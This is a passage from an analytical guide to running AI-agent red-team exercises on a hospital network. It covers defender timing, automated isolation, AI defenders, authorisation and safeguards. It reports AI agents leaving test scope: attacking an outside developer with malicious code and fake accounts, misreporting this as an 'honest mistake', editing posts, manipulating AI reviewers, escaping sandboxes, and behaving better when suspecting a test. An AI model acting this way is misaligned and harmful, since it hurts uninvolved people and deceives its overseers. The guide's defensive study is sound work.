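The ten company runs in *Synthetic APTs* were all on one network, with the same attacking model and the same preset passwords. If those passwords are what made the network easy, the ten successes are close to being one discovery made ten times. A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. When the results of n runs on one network have a correlation of r, they are worth about

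n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs for the purpose of predicting what would happen on other networks. With n = 10 and r = 0.5, that is fewer than two. Two successes in two independent runs give a lower bound of only 16 percent. Nobody can estimate r from a single network, so the value of 0.5 is just an illustration, but adding more networks would clearly be more informative than adding more runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends keeping these sources of variation apart, with separate estimates for repeated attempts, different tasks and different scenarios.

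Ten runs of each kind are also too few for most comparisons of defences. In tests with *Perry* (2025), a system for experiments with decoys, an AI attacker stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of ten with one kind of decoy. If the decoys had no effect, both successes would still fall in the group without decoys about 24 percent of the time.

A larger difference is easier to establish. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small model attack a laboratory system that leaked a password, and the model stole the records in 20 of 20 runs. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, although the true success rate without the leak could still be as high as 16 percent.

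In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a group of agents also stole nothing, but all 90 of their attempts to export the records went to an address that did not exist. Anyone who looked only at the score would have credited the defence. If the hospital's agent fails to reach the patient records, the red team should find out what stopped it before telling the hospital that its defences held.

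## What the exercise should measure about the defence

If an exercise ends with the agent inside the patient-records system, the hospital learns that its defence failed, but not what to change. The alert may have come too late, or nobody may have read it. The red team therefore has to time the defenders' actions as carefully as its own attack.

### What to record

Three of the measures are lengths of time. The time to detect runs from the attacker's first action inside the network to the first alert about it. The time to assess runs from that alert until somebody concludes that the attack is real and decides what to do, including any time the alert waits unread. The time to contain runs from that decision until the attacker can no longer do anything.

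The team can measure how much of the attack the defenders saw by comparing the red team's log with the blue team's. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions, of which 150 appear in the hospital's logs and 12 set off alerts, and the monitoring company reads three of those alerts. More sensors would hardly help this hospital, because its main problem is unread alerts. The team should also count the stages of the attack that the defenders saw, because a defender who notices 6,000 password guesses has seen nearly all of the actions even if they miss the one successful login, which matters most.

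Damage before containment is what the attacker copied, changed or controlled by the time the defenders stopped it. If an agent copies 2,000 patients' records a minute, cutting it off ten minutes sooner prevents it from copying 20,000 of them, even though it reached the records either way.

The exercise cannot measure how much harm false alarms do, because every attack in it is real. The hospital has to count the false alarms in ordinary weeks and work out how much staff time each one took and how much care it interrupted.

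### The race between attacker and defender

The defence stops an attacker only if

D + A + C < T,

where D, A and C are the times to detect, assess and contain, and T is the time the attacker needs to reach its goal. Suppose the hospital's alert comes after 5 minutes, waits 40 minutes in a queue, and leads to containment 15 minutes later. The total is 60 minutes. An attacker who needs two days has barely started by then, but one who needs 45 minutes finished a quarter of an hour ago.

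Timing each step separately shows what to improve. An instant alert would save only five minutes, so the hospital would still lose to the faster attacker. Halving the time in the queue would cut the total to 40 minutes, which would be enough to beat that attacker.

Averages can hide this. Suppose an analyst opens the alert after 10 minutes on nine nights out of ten, and after 310 minutes on the tenth because the person on call sleeps through the phone. The hospital stops the 45-minute attacker on those nine nights, in 30 minutes each time, but the average wait of 40 minutes suggests that the attacker always wins. The red team should report how often the defence won, along with the slowest times.

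An attacker who needs 45 minutes is plausible. In a laboratory test by the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, the agent framework ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes at a cost of €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Most attackers want more than one neglected server, but one would be enough if it held the patient records.

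An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports software flaws, shows that fast detection may achieve little. DIVD CSIRT, the group's incident team, lists it as an attack "involving AI agents". *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent gained full control of the group's ticketing system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. The defenders detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount their first response, and needed another nine hours to contain it, according to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026). Detection took about one percent of the total time, so a faster alert would have made almost no difference to DIVD. A company with paid staff on duty should respond faster, because DIVD's volunteers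 had to assemble in person.

### Many intrusions at once

The extortion group in the hospital's profile attacks 200 targets at the same time. Suppose that 20 of them use the same monitoring company, which has four analysts on duty, and that each intrusion takes one analyst 30 minutes to assess and contain. If all the alerts arrive together, the analysts finish the first four intrusions after 30 minutes, the next four after an hour, and the last four after 150 minutes. In general, the last group is finished after

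⌈N / k⌉ × s,

where N is the number of intrusions, k the number of analysts and s the time each intrusion takes, and the brackets mean rounding up.

All 20 clients survive an attacker who needs two days, but only the first four survive one who needs 45 minutes. Doubling the number of analysts would save four more. To save all 20, the company would need 20 analysts or a way to deal with each intrusion in less than nine minutes.

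A test of one hospital would normally miss this problem, because the monitoring company could give the single intrusion its full attention. With the company's agreement, the red team could replay 19 other sets of alerts at the same time. If the analysts took the alerts in random order, the hospital would have a one-in-five chance of being in the first group.

### Automatic isolation and false alarms

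Software can isolate a suspicious machine from the network without waiting for an analyst. If it acts one minute after the alert, the hospital's total falls from 60 minutes to six. The number of simultaneous intrusions also stops mattering much, because the software can isolate 20 machines as quickly as one.

The drawback is that it isolates healthy machines too. If p is the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that isolation prevents, and F the cost of isolating a healthy machine, automatic isolation pays when pL > (1 − p)F, or

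p > F / (F + L).

Suppose a successful attack would cost the hospital $500,000. Isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, so isolation pays if at least one alert in about 2,500 is real. Isolating the records system by mistake costs $100,000 in cancelled operations, so it pays only if at least one alert in six is real. If one alert in 500 is real, false alarms would cost about $100,000 per real attack for laptops and almost $50 million for the records system, so the hospital should let the software isolate only the laptops. Money is also a poor measure of harm to patients, for example when a surgeon cannot see an allergy list.

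The value of isolation also depends on the attacker's speed. An analyst would stop the two-day attacker within the hour anyway, so L is close to zero and the software adds little except false alarms. Against the 45-minute attacker, L is the whole $500,000.

An exercise should also test whether an attacker can use the software to harm the hospital. A group that wants to disrupt the hospital doesn't need to lock its records if a few suspicious logins will make the hospital disconnect them.

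### How fast real attackers are

Many discussions of attackers' speed cite two figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which covers the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The first is the median time between a criminal group breaking into a network and passing its access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. It fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

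Mandiant attributes the fall to closer cooperation. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group therefore has access almost at once, but may not use it for hours or days. The figure reflects this change in how criminals work together and does not mean that defenders have only 22 seconds to respond. Mandiant's explanation does not involve AI.

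Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may be about to exploit the infection. That makes sense for a team with time to spare, but at a monitoring company with four busy analysts, more urgent alerts mean a longer queue, and the analysts may reach the real attack last.

The other figure is dwell time, which is how long an attacker is in a network before anyone finds out. Its median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise to investigating more cases of espionage and of North Koreans obtaining IT jobs under false pretences. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. A larger share of such cases raises the overall median even if no kind of attacker has slowed down.

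A short dwell time is not necessarily good news either. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, so the dwell time ended after the defence had already failed.

Both figures also stop at the end of 2025. Ten months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described intrusions that used frameworks such as ARTEX. Columbus reports that, with more than two months of 2026 left, the security company CrowdStrike had counted three times as many agentic intrusions in the second half of the year as in the first.

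CrowdStrike's measure, breakout time (how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine), has the same weakness. The average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report to 29 minutes for criminal intruders in its 2026 report. The fastest case took 27 seconds, which CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, now describes as "human speed with better tools". Most of the fall in the average came before anyone had documented an agentic attacker.

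CrowdStrike's executives now consider breakout time obsolete but have not agreed on a replacement. They have also dropped their old target for defenders, which was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in 60. Even if the 60 minutes include the first two steps, an attacker who needs 45 minutes can finish before a defender who only just meets that target. Columbus lists several candidates to replace breakout time, including counting the commands an attacker issues per hour and timing each step of the response separately. Timing each step is the most useful for an exercise, because the hospital can see where it loses time.

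A red team can measure what AI adds by running the same attack on copies of the hospital's network, first at the pace of human intruders and then with an agent, and comparing how often the defenders win.

### AI defenders

If analysts are too slow, the hospital could let an AI agent do more than isolate machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding AI defenders to practice networks that an AI attacker had already beaten. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the company where most of the researchers work.

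Their headline result is that AI defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, later described this as a reduction *by* 0 to 55 percent, which is a different claim. The 55 percent seems to come from a company network where the attacker took 11 machines without a defender and six with one. That is 55 percent as many, or a reduction of 45 percent.

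The range also leaves out the weaker defences. On a practice network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets with no defender, and between 18 and 21 when one defender agent guarded a single machine. On the company network, it took 11 machines against alias2-mini, the same number as with no defender.

The table shows the results from the study's two most realistic networks, one corporate and one military. The defenders had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

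| Network | Defender | Time to first detection | Containment | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | – | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Never | 11 of 13 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | Never | Never | 0 of 15 |

Detection time alone would have been a poor way to rank these defenders. The run with the fastest detection also had the heaviest losses, and in another run the defender never noticed the attack but lost nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that alias2-mini detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Opus, although the times they report show it was about six times faster. alias2-mini then left the default passwords in place and, after four hours, locked itself out of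 its own machine. On the military network it put its firewall rules in the wrong place, but strong passwords already in place kept the attacker out.

Opus, the defender, lost the company network through a mistake that a human could easily have made. It changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker read the new passwords in the logs. Opus still nearly tripled the time the attacker needed, from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. A blue team with human analysts could have used the extra eight hours to respond.

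The drop from complete success to zero in the military result is less impressive than it looks. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended runs ended after less than seven hours. The attacker took only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours. Each row of the table is also a single run, and the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which made the defenders' job easier.

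A more serious problem is that the defenders got their perfect scores on the 30-machine network by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The attacker captured nothing when there was a defender on every machine, or one agent in charge of all of them. But the researchers counted only captured targets, not whether anyone could still use the servers. At the hospital, this defence would keep both the extortion group and the doctors out of the patient records. An exercise with an AI defender should therefore include ordinary users and record how often they cannot do their work.

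*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested automated response in a simulation. Five cooperating defender agents looked for malicious files and restored any machine where they found one, which removed the attacker's access. The attacker combined a language model, which set the strategy, with a program that had learned by trial and error to carry it out. Its four versions compromised at least one machine in 91 to 100 percent of 200 simulated attacks. Language models attacking alone did so in at most 30 percent, and the trained program alone never did.

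These percentages may make automated response look worse than it is, because Shaikh and colleagues' main measure counts a defence as beaten even if it loses one machine and restores it a minute later. The measure does not record how long the attacker kept the machine or what it did there. The attacker had also trained for up to 48 hours in the same simulated environment, which it could not do on a hospital's live network without revealing itself. The language models in the test were small, so the 30 percent does not describe what the best models could do. The study does show that automated defenders behave in predictable ways that an attacker can learn, and if the hospital relies on an automated defender, a red team should look for such patterns.

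### Telling the hospital's agents from hostile ones

Suppose the hospital uses its own agent to draft discharge letters, and every night the agent opens 300 patient records in quick succession. An alert for fast, automated access to records would go off each time, and the staff would soon switch it off. An intruder's agent could then open records just as quickly without being noticed.

Intruders can use the victim's own AI tools, so recognising the software is not enough. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools on the machines it infected and gave them prepared instructions to search for useful files. Mandiant recommends that organisations learn how their AI tools normally behave and look for unusual prompts and data transfers. For example, the letter-writing agent's work does not require the file of a patient who is not leaving, so opening one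 would be unusual whoever gave the instruction.

This works only if the hospital knows what its agents are supposed to do. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests picking a service account (an account that software uses) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. If this takes the hospital's staff two days, they will not be able to judge an agent's behaviour during an attack.

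A red team can test this by running its agent while the hospital's own agents are working. It should record whether the blue team stops the red team's agent, how many legitimate agents the blue team stops by mistake, and how long it takes to withdraw an agent's access. Columbus suggests the time to withdraw access as a measure in its own right. Withdrawal will be quicker if each agent has its own account, because staff can then stop the letter-writing agent without stopping the one that orders supplies.

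### Traces that agents leave

Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI agent, but it is not a reliable one. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human intruders issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. An Amazon decoy system recorded an agent that completed an attack in under 13 minutes, responded in less than half a second and made no syntax errors in 94 logged events. Ordinary scripts are also fast and free of typing errors, however, and an attacker can tell an agent to wait. The agent in one of the Unit 42 campaigns averaged ten or eleven seconds between commands, so an alert set to CrowdStrike's figure would have missed it.

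Another clue is text such as the headings and reasoning notes that, according to Faisal, Unit 42 found in agents' scripts. These help investigators afterwards, but an attacker can remove them, and an analyst on a night shift is unlikely to be reading scripts.

A quick, sensible change of method after a failure is harder to fake or hide. CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an agent switched to another route 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

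CrowdStrike knew it was dealing with agents partly because the attackers had left their frameworks on openly accessible servers. A hospital will seldom have such evidence during an attack, and it can disconnect a machine without proof that the attacker is an AI. The traces are useful because they suggest how long the defenders have to respond. If the attacker found a new route within 29 seconds of the last block, the staff should close the stolen account and isolate the machine at the same time, because an agent may use any gap between the two steps.

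### Whether defenders have the advantage

Some security specialists argue that AI should help defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own network, and that defenders should therefore win when both sides use the same model. A hospital, for example, knows where its patient records are, which accounts can open them and what normal overnight activity looks like. An intruder has to find all this out and may set off alerts in the process.

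The company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was a good test of this argument. The defenders lost both runs, although they had complete knowledge of the network and half an hour to prepare, and in one run they used the same model as the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that better information does not make up for a weaker model when the defence depends on good judgement. The run with Opus on both sides suggests that better information may not be enough even with equal models, since the defender had the administrators' passwords and still overlooked the one on the monitoring system.

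Real defenders also know less than those in the experiment. Britain's FCA found that AI tools were making financial firms question how well they understood the technology they used. The firms could find weaknesses faster than they could check and repair them. Mandiant warns that companies often forget network devices after installing them, and that attackers use these devices because nobody monitors them.

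Two large security vendors think attackers are ahead. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that Unit 42 reached this view in August. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft gave a similar warning in October, saying that AI had cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes. Both companies sell defences against AI-enabled attacks. Their warnings describe the present balance and do not rule out an advantage for defenders who prepare better.

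The argument is most convincing when defenders use their knowledge before an attack, because preparation increases T, the time the attacker needs. With no defenders present, the attacker took about four hours to beat the company network, which had default and reused passwords, and about 48 hours to beat the military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts. An analyst at the hospital could not save that much time by reading alerts faster.

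A red team can check whether the hospital has this advantage. Before the exercise, the staff write down every system that can reach the patient records and every account that can open them. Afterwards, the red team compares this list with the routes its agent found. If the agent got in through a server that was not on the list, the attacker knew that part of the network better than the hospital did.

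## Keeping an agent-run exercise within its authorisation

A server missing from the hospital's list may not belong to the hospital. It could be a supplier's machine, connected to the network so that the supplier's engineers can service the scanners remotely. If the red team's agent breaks into it, the hospital's test becomes an intrusion into a company that did not agree to be tested.

### What makes red teaming lawful

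Red-teamers do things that would be crimes without permission. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids knowingly gaining access to a computer without authorisation, which only someone entitled to control that access can give. Many other countries have similar laws.

Permission from the wrong person may not protect the testers. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, but the sheriff said the county owned the building and the state could not authorise a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

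The permission also needs a scope, which lists the dates of the test and the systems, accounts and people that the team may target. The hospital's chief executive can include the patient-records system, the theatre schedule and the login portal, but leave out any machine attached to a patient.

The rules of engagement set out what the team may touch, do and keep. At the hospital, they might limit the number of password guesses per account, forbid changes to patient records, and require the testers to delete stolen passwords afterwards. Under NIST's definition, these rules also let a team carry out the agreed activities without asking for permission again. This is especially important for an agent that acts every few seconds, because nobody can approve each action.

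### Where an agent strains the agreement

If the hospital keeps its backups with a cloud company, it can authorise an attack on its own account but not on the equipment it shares with other customers. An agent looking for the shortest route to the backups might find a flaw in the shared equipment, and exploiting that flaw could expose the other customers' data.

Suppliers' systems cause a similar problem, because an agent may treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise network. The model downloaded user data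 in bulk and deleted records.

An agent that runs on a commercial model also sends data outside the hospital, because the scaffold passes the text of any file the agent opens to the model's provider. If the agent opens the defence minister's medical file to look for anything useful, the provider receives part of it, even if the testers delete their own copy. The hospital can prevent this by running the model on its own machines or by filling the target folder with invented patient records. Otherwise, it needs a contract with the provider that covers patient data and a legal basis for sending it.

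Rules of engagement are often lists of prohibitions, so the hardest actions to cover are those that nobody foresaw. A human tester who notices an unexpected opening can phone the client and ask before using it, but an agent might use it without asking.

### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI discovered this in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

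In the most serious run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 began with permitted methods. When these failed, it concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and looked there for related projects. It chose one maintained by a developer who had nothing to do with the test.

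Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it. An outside developer examined the code and warned the others. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", made it look as though it had fixed the code, and tried to add the malicious part again. It also edited its earlier posts to make them appear harmless. Nobody approved the change. XenoSpectrum reports that the run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

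AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, which left the scope of the test in about one in five of its runs. In some runs, it planted instructions meant to manipulate AI tools that review code. One agent left public messages offering to work with agents in other runs, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm to anyone.

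The test itself had faults. Some of the agents' instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. An impossible task probably encourages an agent to look for unusual solutions, but the faulty instructions don't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because the model also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outsiders over the internet, and it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

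The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But because nothing had been monitoring the agents themselves, they had up to three days to act.

### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI without internet access, using another model to simulate the results of each action.

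An agent on a long task regularly condenses its record of earlier work into a summary to make room for new text. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model carry on. Even with 16 such statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs.

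The model's answers to questions were better than its behaviour. With about four added statements, it answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A red team therefore learns little about how its agent will behave by asking it before the exercise whether it understands the rules.

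The researchers finally added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction clearly helped, since the attack rate fell from 100 to 12 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4 to 30 percent. A red team would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect than in the model's own notes.

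In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero in 300 runs for Opus 5.5.

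It is uncertain how much safer the newer models are. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, and may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI says it cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is also hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it said that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a real network.

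The results also depend heavily on the scenario. In its September assessment, Anthropic described a simulation, based on an earlier incident, in which the challenge could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. AISI had measured 1 percent or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its own scenarios.

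Anthropic's September assessment also included tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 was the most prone of the models tested to leave its sandbox. The newer models did better, but Anthropic says uncertainty about its test set-up makes it hard to know how worrying their remaining failures are.

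### Why written instructions are not a boundary

An instruction makes an action less likely, while blocking the network connection it needs prevents it unless the agent can defeat the block. The difference grows with the number of runs. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of attacking an outsider in each run, roughly Opus 5's rate in AISI's simulations, and the runs were independent, it would have about a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The rate in an ordinary exercise may be lower, because AISI's simulations started from a record of failed attempts, which may make an agent more willing to try something drastic, but the red team needs to avoid even one break-in at a supplier.

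An exercise on the hospital's network would also give the agent mixed signals like those that preceded these incidents. The team would tell it that the attack is an authorised test, but it would then encounter real machines, employees and suppliers. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 interpreted ordinary facts about the developer, such as their use of AI coding tools, as evidence that the developer was part of the exercise. In a few answers, it also cited the developer's absence from the list of forbidden targets.

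Red teams should write clear instructions. The best argument for relying on those instructions is that models are learning to follow them. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company much less often when Anthropic repeated the situation with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the newest Claude models rarely left their scope in AISI's scenarios. But a team that wants to imitate the hospital's extortion group faithfully would use an open-weight model, which may not have had the same training, so Claude's results are not evidence of how that model would behave.

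Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A model that finds such a claim is false still has no instruction to stay offline, and the false claim may cast doubt on the rest of the prompt.

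Technical limits can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. A red team therefore needs several safeguards that do not all fail for the same reason.

### Safeguards and their cost to realism

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost to realism |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Attacks on outsiders over the internet | High if the imitated attacker works through suppliers or public websites |
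| Narrow credentials that expire | Use of the red team's own access beyond the test or after it | Low, if they match the attacker's starting access |
| List of permitted targets and actions | Attacks on systems that nobody approved | Moderate, as the agent may hit limits that a real attacker would not |
| Human approval of irreversible steps | Deleted records, locked accounts, messages to outsiders | Moderate, as the attack pauses |
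| Independent logging | Gaps or errors in the agent's own account of the attack | None |
| A tested stop | Further damage once something has gone wrong | None until someone uses it |
| Clean-up | Leftover accounts and programs that a real intruder could use | None, as it follows the attack |
| Notifying third parties | Harm to outsiders who do not know they are affected | Low, unless advance notice reaches the blue team |

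**Network isolation.** Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only outside connection should lead to the model, and its keys should stay outside the environment where the agent works. Testers should check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

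A live hospital cannot be sealed off like this, since doctors have to log in from home. The red team can instead route the agent's traffic through a gateway that the team controls and the agent does not, and allow connections only to approved addresses. The main drawback is that the agent cannot attack through a real supplier, though the team can partly make up for this by setting up an imitation one. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a local store of approved tools would have met most of that need.

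**Credentials and permitted targets.** If the exercise starts with a doctor's portal password, the hospital can create an account for an invented doctor, give it an ordinary doctor's access to invented records, and set it to expire on Monday morning. The expiry date does not affect other passwords the agent finds. A supplier's password on the hospital's backup server might work for years, so only a limit on which systems the agent can reach can stop it from using that password elsewhere.

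That limit should list what the agent may attack and block everything else. A list of forbidden targets would not have protected the GitHub developer, whom nobody at AISI had thought of. The drawback is that the agent may spend an hour trying to get past a block that a real attacker would not face. The team should log these attempts so that the hospital does not credit its own defences with stopping the agent.

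**Human approval.** Approval matters most for steps that the team cannot undo, such as encrypting a file server or emailing someone outside the hospital. The team can often replace such a step with a harmless one. For example, the agent could write a small marker file to the records server to prove that it could have encrypted the records. The blue team would not get the alerts that real encryption sets off, but it would still see all the steps that led up to the encryption.

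The person who approves a step should look at the action and its target before reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic found that monitors which read models' reasoning after the event would have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. A tired supervisor might be misled just as easily. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the model's behaviour in tests.

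The log has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot write, since an agent may misreport what it did or edit the record, as Mythos 5 edited its posts. Complete logs also let testers look for earlier problems. After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and that set included its fourth incident. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

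Before the exercise, the hospital should find out how long its own stop procedure takes, which it can only do by using the procedure while an agent is running. AISI needed an hour to shut everything down, and an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that time. Switching off the model is not enough, because programs the agent has started may keep running and accounts it has taken over stay open. The test should therefore measure the time until all activity ends.

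The agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution within the rules. A red team cannot confirm this at the hospital, because the test is meant to find out whether a way in exists. The team can instead tell the agent that "no permitted route found" is an acceptable result, and end the run when the agent reports it.

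**Clean-up and notification.** AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. Prompt removal matters for later runs too, because agents in the July tests reused accounts from earlier ones. At the hospital, the team should use the independent log to remove every added account and program and restore every changed setting, then have the hospital's staff check the result.

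The hospital should agree in advance who will phone a supplier if the agent strays into that supplier's systems, since the supplier may otherwise spend the night investigating what it believes is a real attack. Warning every supplier beforehand would be safer, but a supplier's engineer might mention the test to the hospital's security staff. Telling one named contact at each supplier is a reasonable compromise.

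None of these safeguards depends on the agent behaving well, and AISI now asks the same of evaluation environments in general. The limits on outside targets reduce realism the most, but the red team could not lawfully have attacked those targets anyway.

### European rules for tests on live systems

Threat-led penetration tests take place on live systems, so financial regulators had to deal with many of these risks before anyone used agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) mandates these tests and requires financial firms to apply risk controls that protect data, equipment and critical services, including those of other firms. The European Commission's regulation on threat-led testing sets out the detailed requirements.

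The control team is responsible for managing the test's risks, which it assesses beforehand and keeps under review. If the test endangers data, equipment or critical services, the head of the control team can suspend it. If a bank's test used an agent, that person would need to be able to stop the agent directly, because it could do the damage in less time than it takes to phone the testers.

DORA requires testers to have a good reputation and proven expertise, and to hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. They also need an independent assessment of how they manage the risks of testing, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The Commission's regulation also requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. These requirements apply to people, so meeting them does not establish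 whether an agent is fit to use. A bank could ask for equivalent evidence about the agent, such as records of how often it acted outside its authorised scope on a copy of the network. The bank should also check whether the testers' insurance covers actions that no person chose.

DORA is clearer about suppliers. If a test includes a technology supplier's systems, the bank must arrange for the supplier to take part and remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. If the test could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms may test the supplier together, with one of them directing the work. This suits a shared cloud service better than having each bank send its own agent.

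After the attack, the testers must restore the systems, securely delete the passwords they obtained and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. A bank whose testers use a commercial model should also require secure deletion of the provider's copies of those passwords.

The regulation's reporting schedule fits agents less well. Testers have to update the control team at least once a week, which is reasonable when people spend days on each stage. An agent such as GPT-6.2 Astra can finish a whole attack within hours, so a bank that kept to the minimum might not learn of an agent's mistake until several days after the attack ended.

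## What red teams should not imitate, build or publish

A hospital's chief executive can authorise testers to encrypt the hospital's files or to phone a secretary in a cardiologist's cloned voice. That authority covers the hospital's systems, but it leaves open whether testers should frighten or deceive people who never agreed to it, and what they should do with their attack tools afterwards.

### Attacks that need a stand-in

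Some attacker behaviour is too dangerous for a red team to copy, even for the sake of a faithful emulation, because the team could not undo it or stop it in time.

Self-spreading code is hard to stop even when its author means no harm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. If a similar program on the hospital's network doubled the number of infected machines every five minutes, and the testers needed an hour to shut it down, one infected machine could become 4,096. The testers can instead use a central program to move between machines, limit how many they enter, and switch the program off when they need to.

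Other attacks need different substitutes.

| Behaviour to leave out | Stand-in | What it tests | What it fails to test |
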